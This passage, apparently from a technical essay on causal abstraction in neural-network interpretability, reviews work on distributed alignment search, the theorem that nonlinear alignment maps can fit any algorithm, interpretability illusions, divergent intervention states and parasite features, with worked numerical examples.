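|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
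| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the new coordinates, the intervention copies Y₂ into Y₁ instead of setting Y₁ to a fixed value. The concepts also no longer have separate variable clusters, because the first is now Y₁ ⊕ Y₂ and the second is Y₂, so both depend on Y₂.

A change outside the safe class must break some abstraction, but it can spare a particular one. Suppose the blocks are {X₁, X₂} and {X₃, X₄}, and the concepts are X₁ ⊕ X₂ and X₃ ⊕ X₄. The new coordinates are

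(Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, Y₄) = (X₁ ⊕ X₃, X₂ ⊕ X₃, X₃, X₄).

This mixes X₃ into the first block, but Y₁ ⊕ Y₂ still equals X₁ ⊕ X₂ because X₃ appears twice and cancels. The concepts therefore keep their separate clusters.

Zaghw and colleagues conclude that this abstraction still holds, but I think that is clearly true only of the map τ. The transported version of "set X₁ and X₂ to 0" sets Y₁ and Y₂ to the current value of Y₃, so it isn't a hard intervention. We could set Y₁ and Y₂ to 0 instead, which works if the four variables don't affect one another. But suppose X₃ is always the opposite of X₁, and X₄ always equals X₂. Then Y₃ has to be the opposite of Y₁ ⊕ Y₃, which is impossible when Y₁ is 0.

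The theorem is useful because some methods for learning blocks, under certain assumptions, recover each block as a whole but not the order of the blocks or the coordinates inside them. By the theorem, two researchers could get different coordinates from such a method and still intervene on the same concepts, as long as each uses whole blocks and the right functions τᵢ. The theorem doesn't help them find the blocks or the functions.

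### Moving an intervention between autoencoders

Zaghw and colleagues tried this on artificial data generated from two pairs of numbers, (s₁, u₁) and (s₂, u₂). The concepts were s₁ and s₂. They trained autoencoders to compress each ten-dimensional observation into two blocks of two coordinates and reconstruct it. Each block had its own decoder, and the model added the two decoders' outputs.

They trained one reference model and ten others, and kept those with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. The reference model and four of the ten met this threshold. The other six had errors of about 0.1.

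To set s₁ in the reference model, the researchers moved its block to the nearest point with the desired value of s₁. They needed a rule for choosing the point because many points share a value of s₁ but differ in u₁, and the high-level model doesn't distinguish between them. They then translated the edited block into the coordinates of each of the other models, using a map fitted to pairs of encodings of the same observations.

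The correct result was the observation the data generator would produce if only s₁ changed. The error was about 0.007 in the reference model and at most 0.012 in the other four, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone. So the transfer added little error, and u₁ and the other pair of numbers stayed roughly the same.

The conditions were favorable, since the decoders had the same additive structure as the data generator and the researchers used labeled examples to find the concepts. They also excluded most of the additional models before testing interventions. The experiment shows that the transfer can work once a model has learned suitable blocks, but it provides little evidence about how often language models learn such blocks.

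### Distributed abstraction and separate mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull formally define distributed abstraction in two steps. An invertible map turns the low-level model into an intermediate model, and the high-level model must be a constructive abstraction of that intermediate model. They prove that every distributed abstraction is a strong abstraction in their framework, which allows low-level interventions that aren't hard. A high-level model whose two concepts lie along perpendicular but rotated directions can therefore qualify, although it fails Beckers and Halpern's definition, which allows only hard interventions.

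The invertible map must send inputs to inputs, and the intermediate model must not contain causal loops. Rotating a single layer is safe because units in the same layer don't affect each other. The four-variable example with X₃ opposite to X₁ breaks the rule against loops because Y₃ depends on itself.

Two concepts with separate clusters may still share the low-level mechanisms that compute them. Lorenz and Tull define a stricter form, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each high-level mechanism corresponds to its own part of the low-level model. Checking for it involves tracing causes backwards from a concept's cluster, stopping at the clusters of the concept's direct causes in the high-level model. In a deterministic model, the variables found this way must not belong to any other concept's cluster. If chance is involved, the sets found for different concepts usually must not overlap.

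For example, suppose W affects Z, and Z affects both X and Y. The high-level model leaves out Z and has W affect X and Y directly. Tracing back from either X or Y leads to Z. If everything is deterministic, we can treat Z as two identical copies, one for each concept. If Z is partly random, separate copies could disagree, so the abstraction isn't mechanism-level unless we move Z into W's cluster.

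This matters when editing how a network computes a concept. An intervention can set X without setting Y, but changing the mechanism for Z affects how the network computes both. The hand-built equality network doesn't have this problem, because no variable is used to compute both equality tests. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice are mechanism-level.

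### Rotated, slanted and crowded directions

Many concepts in neural networks seem to correspond to directions, and the angles between the directions determine which concepts we can set independently. The table compares three cases in a layer with two neurons. In each case, the layer's state is the sum of the concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept.

| Concept directions | Map that separates them | Joint settings the layer can represent |
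|---|---|---|
| Two, perpendicular but rotated | A rotation | All |
| Two, slanted | An invertible linear map | All |
| Three, 120° apart | None | Only some, such as those with one active concept |

The rotated equality network is an example of the perpendicular case.

For the slanted case, suppose concept p has the direction (1, 0) and concept q has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The state is then (p + 0.6q, 0.8q). If p and q are both 1, the state is (1.6, 0.8). We can recover q by dividing the second number by 0.8, then recover p by subtracting 0.6q from the first. To raise p to 3, we add 2 to the first number, which leaves q at 1.

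No rotation can give both concepts their own coordinate, because rotations preserve angles. Suppose we keep the original axes and treat the first number as p's cluster. We copy p from a source with p = 3 and q = 0, whose state is (3, 0). Swapping in the source's first number gives (3, 0.8), where q is still 1 but p is 2.4 instead of 3.

An invertible linear map avoids this error, but it becomes more sensitive to small errors in the layer's state as the directions get closer together. If they are one degree apart, the resulting error in q can be 57 times as large.

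In the third case, the arrangement from *Toy Models of Superposition*, setting all three concepts to 1 gives the same state as setting all three to 0, so no change of coordinates can separate these two settings.

Some joint settings still work, because the state determines all three strengths when none is negative and at least one is 0. For the setting (1, 1, 0), the readings along the three directions are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Subtracting the lowest reading from each and dividing by 1.5 gives back 1, 1 and 0. But the toy models replace negative readings with 0, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. That decoder recovers only settings with at most one active concept, so the permitted joint interventions depend on what later layers do with the state.

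More generally, a linear map can separate a set of directions only if none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

### Features that are almost perpendicular

When a large layer has more features than dimensions, their directions can still be nearly perpendicular, so changing one feature might disturb each of the others only slightly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, derive a limit on the total disturbance in a simplified linear model with d features. They compare the model's output after a feature changes by δ with the output that a perfectly isolated change would give. Averaged over features, the expected squared difference is at most

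½‖A‖²(d − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²).

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the features can affect the output, K is the number of active features, σ² is the variance of their strengths, and μ is the average squared overlap between two features. If all the features are perpendicular, μ and the limit are both 0.

With more features than dimensions, μ cannot be 0. The Welch bound implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1, where m is the number of dimensions. For the three directions in a plane, both sides equal 0.5. With 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, (d − 1)μ is at least about 27. A typical overlap could then be as small as 0.02, but each feature overlaps with tens of thousands of others. The formula gives only an upper limit on the disturbance, which may be much smaller in practice.

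Miller and colleagues also tested whether reducing the overlaps helps. They inserted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 latents into Gemma 2 2B, trained it with a penalty on overlaps, and then fine-tuned the rest of the model on mathematics problems. They found 12 latents for men's first names and swapped one for another while the model solved 30 word problems, for 3,960 cases in all. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

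The evidence on side effects is weaker. The model's text after a swap overlapped slightly more with its original text under the strongest penalty than under no penalty (0.773 compared with 0.763), but it overlapped less under the two weaker penalties. Getting the same answer is also an easy test of isolation because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the names have no bearing on the arithmetic. Since they retrained the model to suit the autoencoder, the results show that we can make features easier to change separately, not that we can find such features in an existing network.

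### Measuring the remaining error

If separation is imperfect, we need a measure of how far the two levels disagree. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) measure the distance between the results of the two calculations in the consistency condition. They define an abstraction's error as the largest such distance over all permitted interventions and background settings, using the most favorable translation of the background settings. The error is 0 if and only if the abstraction is exact.

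The answer depends on how we measure distance between high-level states. A researcher who doesn't care about one variable can give it a weight of 0, and the same abstraction may then count as perfect. τ can also turn small errors in the low-level model into large ones, as with the directions one degree apart.

Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average the error over background settings or give the probability that it exceeds some size. Another version accounts for how people usually carry out a high-level intervention. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F won't superheat one corner and freeze the rest, so a model of room temperature can reasonably give that possibility very little weight.

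The average error from a swap can be much smaller than the largest error. In the slanted example, swapping the first coordinate gives p an error of 0.6 times the difference in q between the source and the base. If q is always 0 or 1, the largest error is 0.6. But if q is 1 on only 1% of inputs, and the source and base are chosen independently, about 98% of swaps have no error and the average error is about 0.012.

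Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose how to measure similarity, how often each intervention occurs and how to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy is the special case where similarity means only whether the outputs match, and the summary is the average. It can therefore be close to 100% even if a rare combination of concepts always gives the wrong result.

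## What does an alignment prove if any invertible map is allowed?

An alignment map φ has to be invertible and treat each layer separately, but it can otherwise be as complicated as we like. Complicated maps are worth allowing because no rotation can separate concepts that a network stores by magnitude. But Sutter and colleagues proved, under five assumptions, that allowing all such maps makes any algorithm for a task a distributed abstraction of any network that solves the task. An algorithm here is a high-level model with the same inputs and outputs as the network.

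The theorem is about input-restricted abstraction, which only permits interventions that set a cluster to a value it takes on some input, either in an ordinary run or after other such interventions. Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests this form of abstraction in practice, because interchange interventions meet this restriction.

### A perfect alignment with the wrong algorithm

To see how the proof works, suppose a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has to output x₁. Its hidden layer has two neurons, the first copying x₁ and the second copying x₂. The network outputs 1 if the first neuron is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the second neuron has no effect on the output.

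A roundabout algorithm for the same task first computes V, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. It then outputs V if x₂ is 0 and the opposite of V if x₂ is 1. The answer is always x₁, but the network doesn't compute it this way. For the base input (0, 0) and the source input (0, 1), setting V to its source value changes the algorithm's answer to 1. No exchange of neuron values between these two inputs can make the network output 1, because the first neuron is 0 in both.

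We can still build an alignment map with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%:

1. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4. Let φ send the hidden state for input n to the point (n, n).
2. Use the first coordinate as the cluster for V. The function τ translates 1 and 4 as V = 0, and 2 and 3 as V = 1. The second coordinate is left over.
3. Swapping the first coordinate from source s into base b gives the point (s, b). If s and b differ, no input produces this point, so we can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ sends it to. Choose (answer, 10s + b), where "answer" is what the algorithm outputs after the same swap.

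In the example, the base is input 1 and the source is input 2. The swap gives (2, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps to the hidden state (1, 21). The first neuron is now 1, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The same method works for all 12 pairs of different inputs, and for the other four the swap changes nothing.

The network's only contribution is to turn a 1 in the first neuron into an output of 1. We chose everything else when we defined φ. A suitable map exists for each of the 2¹² = 4,096 ways to assign answers to the 12 mixed points.

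We have defined φ at only 16 points, but Sutter and colleagues show how to extend such a map to every possible state and keep it invertible. Their general proof follows the same plan, one layer at a time. Each new coordinate is enough to identify the whole hidden state, so each variable can be computed from its own cluster. After a swap, the coordinates together determine the algorithm's answer, and φ⁻¹ maps them to an unused hidden state that makes the network give that answer.

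### The five assumptions

Each assumption removes one obstacle to this construction.

| Assumption | Why the proof needs it |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one | There are always enough unused hidden states for the mixed points |
| Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer | φ can label each input |
| In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that produces it | φ⁻¹ can produce any answer |
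| The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Every variable gets a coordinate, and one is left over |
| The network solves the task | The two models agree when there is no swap |

The first assumption holds for text and digital images. In support of the second, Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random initial weights gives different inputs different hidden states with probability 1. They also ran 1,280,000 inputs through a trained equality network and found no two with the same hidden state in any of ten repetitions. The third assumption can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though earlier research suggests that such models can produce almost every output in practice.

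The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. That map may be too complicated to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some.

### Experiments with more powerful maps

They first repeated the original DAS experiment on the equality task, using networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, and compared three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were and searched for the best ones to assign to each concept. The second was a rotation, as in ordinary DAS. The third was a reversible neural network, which is invertible but nonlinear.

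With rotations, the algorithm that computes both equality tests fitted much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, as in the original experiment. It fitted almost perfectly in every layer with nonlinear maps. So the drop in the third layer, which had seemed to show that the network had already combined the two results, depends on using rotations.

The most powerful maps also reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training.

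One algorithm didn't fit the network under any kind of map. It stores a copy of the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50%, even though the theorem implies that a suitable map exists if the network meets the assumptions. The nonlinear map scored over 99% on its training examples when there were 1,000 of them, but with 1,280,000 it never got above 55%, even on the training examples. It could memorise a small sample but probably lacked the capacity to learn the full function. This may be partly because inputs with the same equality results have very similar hidden states. In the third layer, the closest such states were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different results.

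The next experiments used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other name.

Only the two larger models learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for all the untrained models and worse for the two small models after training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the small models' activations collapse into a few directions late in training, which makes information about the input harder to extract.

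An algorithm can fit a network that can't do the task, even though the theorem assumes the network can. The proof needs this assumption only for runs without a swap, and IIA counts only runs with one. A swap between two different inputs almost always gives a mixed state, and the choice of φ⁻¹ determines the network's answer from that state.

The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training. A map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fitted perfectly only later. Rotations came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. Their scores roughly followed the model's performance, although they sometimes exceeded it.

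Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. The input was three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did. One algorithm computes "first and second pairs match" and "second and third pairs match", then checks whether either is true. The other computes "second pair matches" and "first or third pair matches", then checks whether both are true. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, performing swaps during training and rewarding the answers the chosen algorithm predicts.

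In the second layer, where the training swaps took place, the right algorithm scored perfectly under rotations in each network, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first network and 65% in the second. Under nonlinear maps, the right and wrong algorithms both scored almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that we can learn little about which algorithm a network uses from a high IIA under a powerful map. It is weaker evidence that rotations can distinguish right from wrong algorithms in general, because the training had placed each variable in its own group of neurons, which made it easy to find with a rotation.

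### The older debate about physical computation

Philosophers had already encountered this problem when asking what makes a physical object perform a computation. To say that it does, we need a rule that translates the object's states into states of the computation. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if we accept any translation, ordinary objects such as rocks and walls perform practically any computation. For example, a rock that passes through three physical states performs a computation with the steps A, B, A if we label the first and third states "A" and the second "B". Philosophers call these triviality arguments.

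David Chalmers replied that the labels only fit what the rock happened to do. A real implementation must also have parts that correspond to the parts of the computation, and its parts must interact in the right way in situations that didn't arise. Causal abstraction makes this reply precise by using clusters as the parts and interventions as the situations that didn't arise.

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because the theorem's alignments also meet these causal requirements. They illustrate the problem with a circuit for the equality task. One component, D₁, checks whether the first pair is equal. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and the output copies D₂. Nothing depends on D₁, and no component records B₂, the result of the second equality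 test.

But B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ are equal, so we can translate D₁ and D₂ into the results of the two tests and back. To set the first result to 0, we set D₁ to 0 and make D₂ output 1 when the second pair is unequal. Under this translation, the algorithm with two separate tests is a perfect abstraction of a circuit that finds the answer in one step.

Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. With the translation, we can control the circuit exactly as the algorithm predicts and set either test's result without changing the other. But they don't think every true claim of this kind is a good explanation. We have usually seen only a small sample of a system's behavior, and we want to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training.

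Suppose a child can solve the equality task with shapes and faces. If she uses a general algorithm for comparing pairs, and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should be able to solve it with arrows too. The alignment map for the two-bit network doesn't support this kind of prediction, because we chose its values for four inputs and would have to choose more if the network received a fifth.

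The same problem affects value transfer. Our map gives the right value of V on all four inputs, even though the network never computes V. Similarly, a map could give the correct warmth for every state in a test set even if the AI's model has no concept of warmth. It could then give arbitrary scores to new states the AI considers when planning.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss three conditions for an internal state to represent something: the state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be capable of being wrong. The last condition can fail if we always choose the algorithm that fits best. Suppose a network wrongly treats one pair of different objects as equal. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network better than a correct equality test does, but under that algorithm the network hasn't made a mistake. To say that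 it has, we must sometimes prefer a simpler algorithm that fits less well. We need a similar preference to say that an AI is wrong about whether people are happy.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the theorem's maps are contrived, noting that even multi-layered reversible networks failed to learn them. The networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but they fitted the two algorithms based on equality tests almost perfectly. The difficulty of learning a map therefore offers only partial protection.

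### Penalties for complexity

One response to the theorem is to trust simple maps more than complicated ones. Researchers had a similar dispute about probes, which predict concepts from activations. A powerful probe might itself compute the concept instead of finding it in the network.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed giving words arbitrary labels and testing whether the probe could learn those too. If so, its success on real labels could be memorisation. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued for using the most accurate probe available if the aim is to measure how much information a layer contains. They also proposed reporting the best accuracy at each level of probe complexity. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested measuring how short a description of the labels can be, given the network's representations. Pimentel also worked on the theorem, and he and his colleagues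 say the dispute was never resolved.

The trade-off between an alignment map's complexity and its accuracy is informative when we compare networks. In the largest Pythia model, the number of map layers needed for a near-perfect fit fell as the model learned the task, which suggests that training made the variable easier to find. A single network is harder to judge because nobody knows how many layers are too many. The answer also depends on whether we measure complexity by the number of layers, their width or the amount of data needed to train the map. Any penalty on complexity assumes that networks store concepts in ways that are simple by the chosen measure.

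Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss concepts that a network uses, but if we allow non-linear maps, we have no principled way to decide how complex they should be.

### Untrained networks and unseen inputs

Another check is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network and measure its score. This assumes that an untrained network doesn't implement the algorithm, so any success must come from the map. In the Pythia results, nonlinear maps scored 100% on the untrained models, so no trained model could do better, even one that had learned the task. A high score on the untrained network is a good reason to distrust the map, but it doesn't show that the trained network lacks the variable.

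Testing a map on new inputs comes closer to what Geiger and colleagues want, but the result can depend on how new the inputs are. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the maps no longer aligned the algorithm with the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, nonlinear maps still fitted perfectly and rotations did fairly well. So the maps for the untrained model had probably learned facts about particular names, while the trained model handled different names in a similar way.

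This test gave the right result here, but unseen inputs don't always expose a false alignment. The objects in the equality task were random vectors, so the test objects were new too, yet nonlinear maps still scored over 80% on an untrained network. In the networks with a known algorithm, nonlinear maps also fitted the wrong algorithm on new objects. Testing on new inputs therefore exposes a false alignment only if those inputs differ from the old ones in ways the alignment can't handle, as the new names did.

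Steele, Wen and Han (2026) combine several of these checks in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave language models short texts in which, for example, a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. They used DAS to find a subspace of at most four dimensions that controls which color the model gives, and compared it with random subspaces. They then tested whether a subspace trained on one type of context, such as someone's belief, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. It did, and it worked far better than the random subspaces in all three model families they tested. A map that had memorized facts about beliefs would probably have failed this test.

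### Allowing only linear maps

The simplest restriction, allowing only rotations or other invertible linear maps, blocks the false alignment with the two-bit network. For the base (0, 0), any swap under a linear map gives the first neuron the value αs₁ + βs₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the source's bits, and α and β depend on the map. The algorithm's answer is 1 for the sources (0, 1) and (1, 0), so α and β must both be above 0.5. The source (1, 1) then gives the neuron a value above 1, so the network outputs 1 when the algorithm's answer is 0.

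Under a linear map, the result of a swap depends on the base and the source in a fixed way, so the map can't handle each mixed state separately. The theorem's proof therefore doesn't work for linear maps.

Restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant concepts linearly, so using it to find out how the network stores them is circular. A failed search might mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that it stores the concept nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is some support for using linear maps, but most searches only look for linear variables.

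Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think that a concept is stored linearly. They found that rotations followed the largest Pythia model's performance, which inclined them to accept the linear hypothesis in that case, but they couldn't support this intuition with an argument. Linear maps can also produce false alignments, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features*.

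### Several algorithms for one network

Even a very strict limit on maps may not leave a single explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two bits. The network was small enough for them to try every group of neurons as a cluster, so they didn't need rotations or any other learned map. Both candidate algorithms they tested reached an IIA of 100%, and each fitted in several different places in the network.

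There is more than one sensible way to compute XOR. We can check whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, or we can check whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is. These algorithms use different intermediate variables but always give the same output. Swaps are supposed to tell them apart. But XOR has only four inputs, which give 16 base-source pairs for each variable, so an algorithm has few chances to fail. A task with more inputs would allow more tests, but trying every cluster quickly becomes impossible. Méloux and colleagues therefore can't say how many explanations a large language model would have.

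An explanation is incomplete if its algorithm fits in several places. Zaghw and colleagues make the related point that an exact transformation doesn't specify where the low-level model represents each high-level variable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if we only want to predict or control a network, since any explanation that lets us do so is enough. This is less reassuring for value transfer, because two maps can agree on every tested state and still give different scores to a new state. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter criteria and checking an explanation in several complementary ways.

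*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying that algorithm. The method makes variants of each network that should preserve its algorithm, then compares the variants' hidden states. Sun and Toneva tested it on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of these sorted the numbers and two counted them. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups and 0.43 within the sorting group.

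This could let researchers study a small network and apply the results to a larger one. But the comparison measures how well a linear map can turn one network's hidden states into the other's, so it brings back a form of the linear assumption. It also doesn't identify any variables, so it can't provide the map τ that value transfer requires.

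## Can linear and rotated maps also produce false alignments?

Allowing only rotations or other invertible linear maps blocks the proof that any algorithm fits any network, but false alignments can still occur. Swapping activations along a single direction can produce one if that direction overlaps with two others, one along which activations differ between the inputs and one that can change the output.

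### Combining an ignored direction with an inactive one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that copies its input x to its output. The hidden layer has three units with values (x, 0, x), and the output is

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The first unit is disconnected, since it varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is 0 on every input but would change the output if it had another value. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

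Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. If we instead leave h₃ alone and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, h₁ + h₂ takes its source value of 5 while h₁ − h₂ keeps its base value of 1. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The dormant unit h₂ is 0 in both the base and the source, but the swap activates it by splitting the difference in h₁ equally between h₁ and h₂.

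Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found an example in GPT-2 Small. To complete sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, the model partly relies on whether the repeated name came first or second. Earlier research had traced this information from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to others in later layers. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them but seemed to contribute little. Its 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later.

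They used DAS to find one direction for name position among these neurons and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
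| Learned direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the ignored part of the direction is whatever does not affect where three important attention heads attend. Removing it barely changes the direction's effect, whereas the MLP direction loses most of its effect when its ignored part is removed. Swapping the whole MLP state even helps the model slightly. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which all information at a given position must pass through, and checking any direction with further experiments.

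### Is it a mistake to use an ignored direction?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that a faithful direction can fail the same test. In the three-unit network, h₃ is clearly the right direction, but part of it has no effect on the output. The output depends only on 2h₂ + h₃, so raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. If we remove this part from the h₃ direction, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and has only 20% of its original effect.

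That figure depends on the length of the remaining vector. Wu and colleagues leave it shortened, while Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which returns the output to 5. According to a footnote in the reply, however, rescaling makes the loss larger. The illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and 100% with it, so the test can't distinguish the right direction from the wrong one here. Only one direction affects this network's output. The test is more informative for the MLP block in GPT-2, where 768 directions affect the output.

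The more general objection still holds. A network's inputs determine the directions in which its states vary, and these need not be perpendicular to the directions that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues would call the GPT-2 result a fact about geometry rather than an illusion.

They also doubt that there was much to explain. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, while in their own experiments, swapping a direction in the residual stream after the same layer changed it about 70% of the time. A large percentage in the table also doesn't mean that the answer changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for it falls by about half, but the model still gives the same name. Makelov and colleagues argue that 46.7% is substantial for a single block, because three blocks with effects of that size would change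 the answer.

In another experiment, they looked for directions that change a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, and fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues point out, this can only show that some direction makes the model give the source's answer, which is true of almost any model.

The strongest evidence of an illusion comes from another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even larger effect. Such a direction can't reflect anything the block learned. Makelov and colleagues can't rule out that the trained block contains two real signals about name position that cancel out, and that the swap separates them. But they find it implausible that every block in a similar position contains signals that cancel so exactly.

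### States that no input produces

Switching on a dormant unit puts the network in a state that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such states divergent and show that most kinds of intervention create them.

Swapping whole neurons can also produce unnatural states. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural states fill a circle of radius 1. If we take the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that such swaps always give natural states only if every combination of the neurons' natural values is natural.

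Whether a divergent state matters depends on the claim the experiment is meant to support. The state is often harmless if later layers respond as they would to a natural state, for example because they only use the sign of a coordinate and the sign hasn't changed. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of the paper's examples, adding the average difference between two classes to a state of class B makes a small network answer "A", but only because this activates a unit that is never active for natural states of either class.

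The same state can cause problems later. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a third possible answer, C. When the signal is 0.8, the network answers "C" after the intervention, although no natural state in the example would produce that answer at that signal level. A researcher who tested only contexts with a weak signal would miss this behavior.

To reduce the risk, they train alignment maps to keep swapped states close to natural states that have the intended values. On an artificial task with ten classes, this cut the distance between swapped and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The maps also worked better on classes outside their training data. But a hidden pathway could still be active even when the distance is small.

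Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of distance from natural states were worse than chance at identifying the swaps that depended on the pathways, because those swaps tended to be closer to natural states than the other successful swaps.

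A better test forced later neurons back into the ranges they have on natural inputs with the same answer and measured how much of the swap's effect disappeared. This worked when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of their ranges, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. On the same task, when the pathways were of a kind the test can detect, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through these pathways. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5% in GPT-2.

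Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful swaps in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on neurons leaving their natural ranges. The share was about 30% for a verb agreement task in Qwen2.5-7B, but only when the researchers kept DAS from using the directions that normally carry the information. Hidden pathways of this kind therefore seem rare in ordinary experiments on these models, although the test would miss many pathways that stay within natural ranges.

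### Parasite features

*Parasite Features*, by Sutter and colleagues, shows that two directions the model uses for unrelated purposes are enough to produce a false alignment, even without an ignored or dormant direction. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two classes, with readings above a threshold δ_d for one class and below −δ_d for the other. A steering direction controls the output, which is of one kind when the reading is above a threshold δ_s and of another kind when it is below −δ_s. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move states along the steering direction.

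Their example adds a neuron to a language model that correctly matches verbs to subjects. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, but it has no outgoing connections. Suppose another coordinate encodes grammatical number and is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model outputs a plural verb whenever that coordinate is positive. All the subjects are singular, like "the man" and "the woman". The deliberately absurd hypothesis is that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones.

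We swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both coordinates, which replaces the base's gender + number with the source's and keeps the base's gender − number. With a masculine base, (−1, −0.5), and a feminine source, (1, −0.5), the sum rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and the difference stays at −0.5. The new state is (0, 0.5), so the model outputs a plural verb for "the man".

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Verb | Hypothesis |
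|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (0, 0.5) | plural | plural |
| woman | man | (0, −1.5) | singular | singular |
| man | man | (−1, −0.5) | singular | singular |
| woman | woman | (1, −0.5) | singular | plural |

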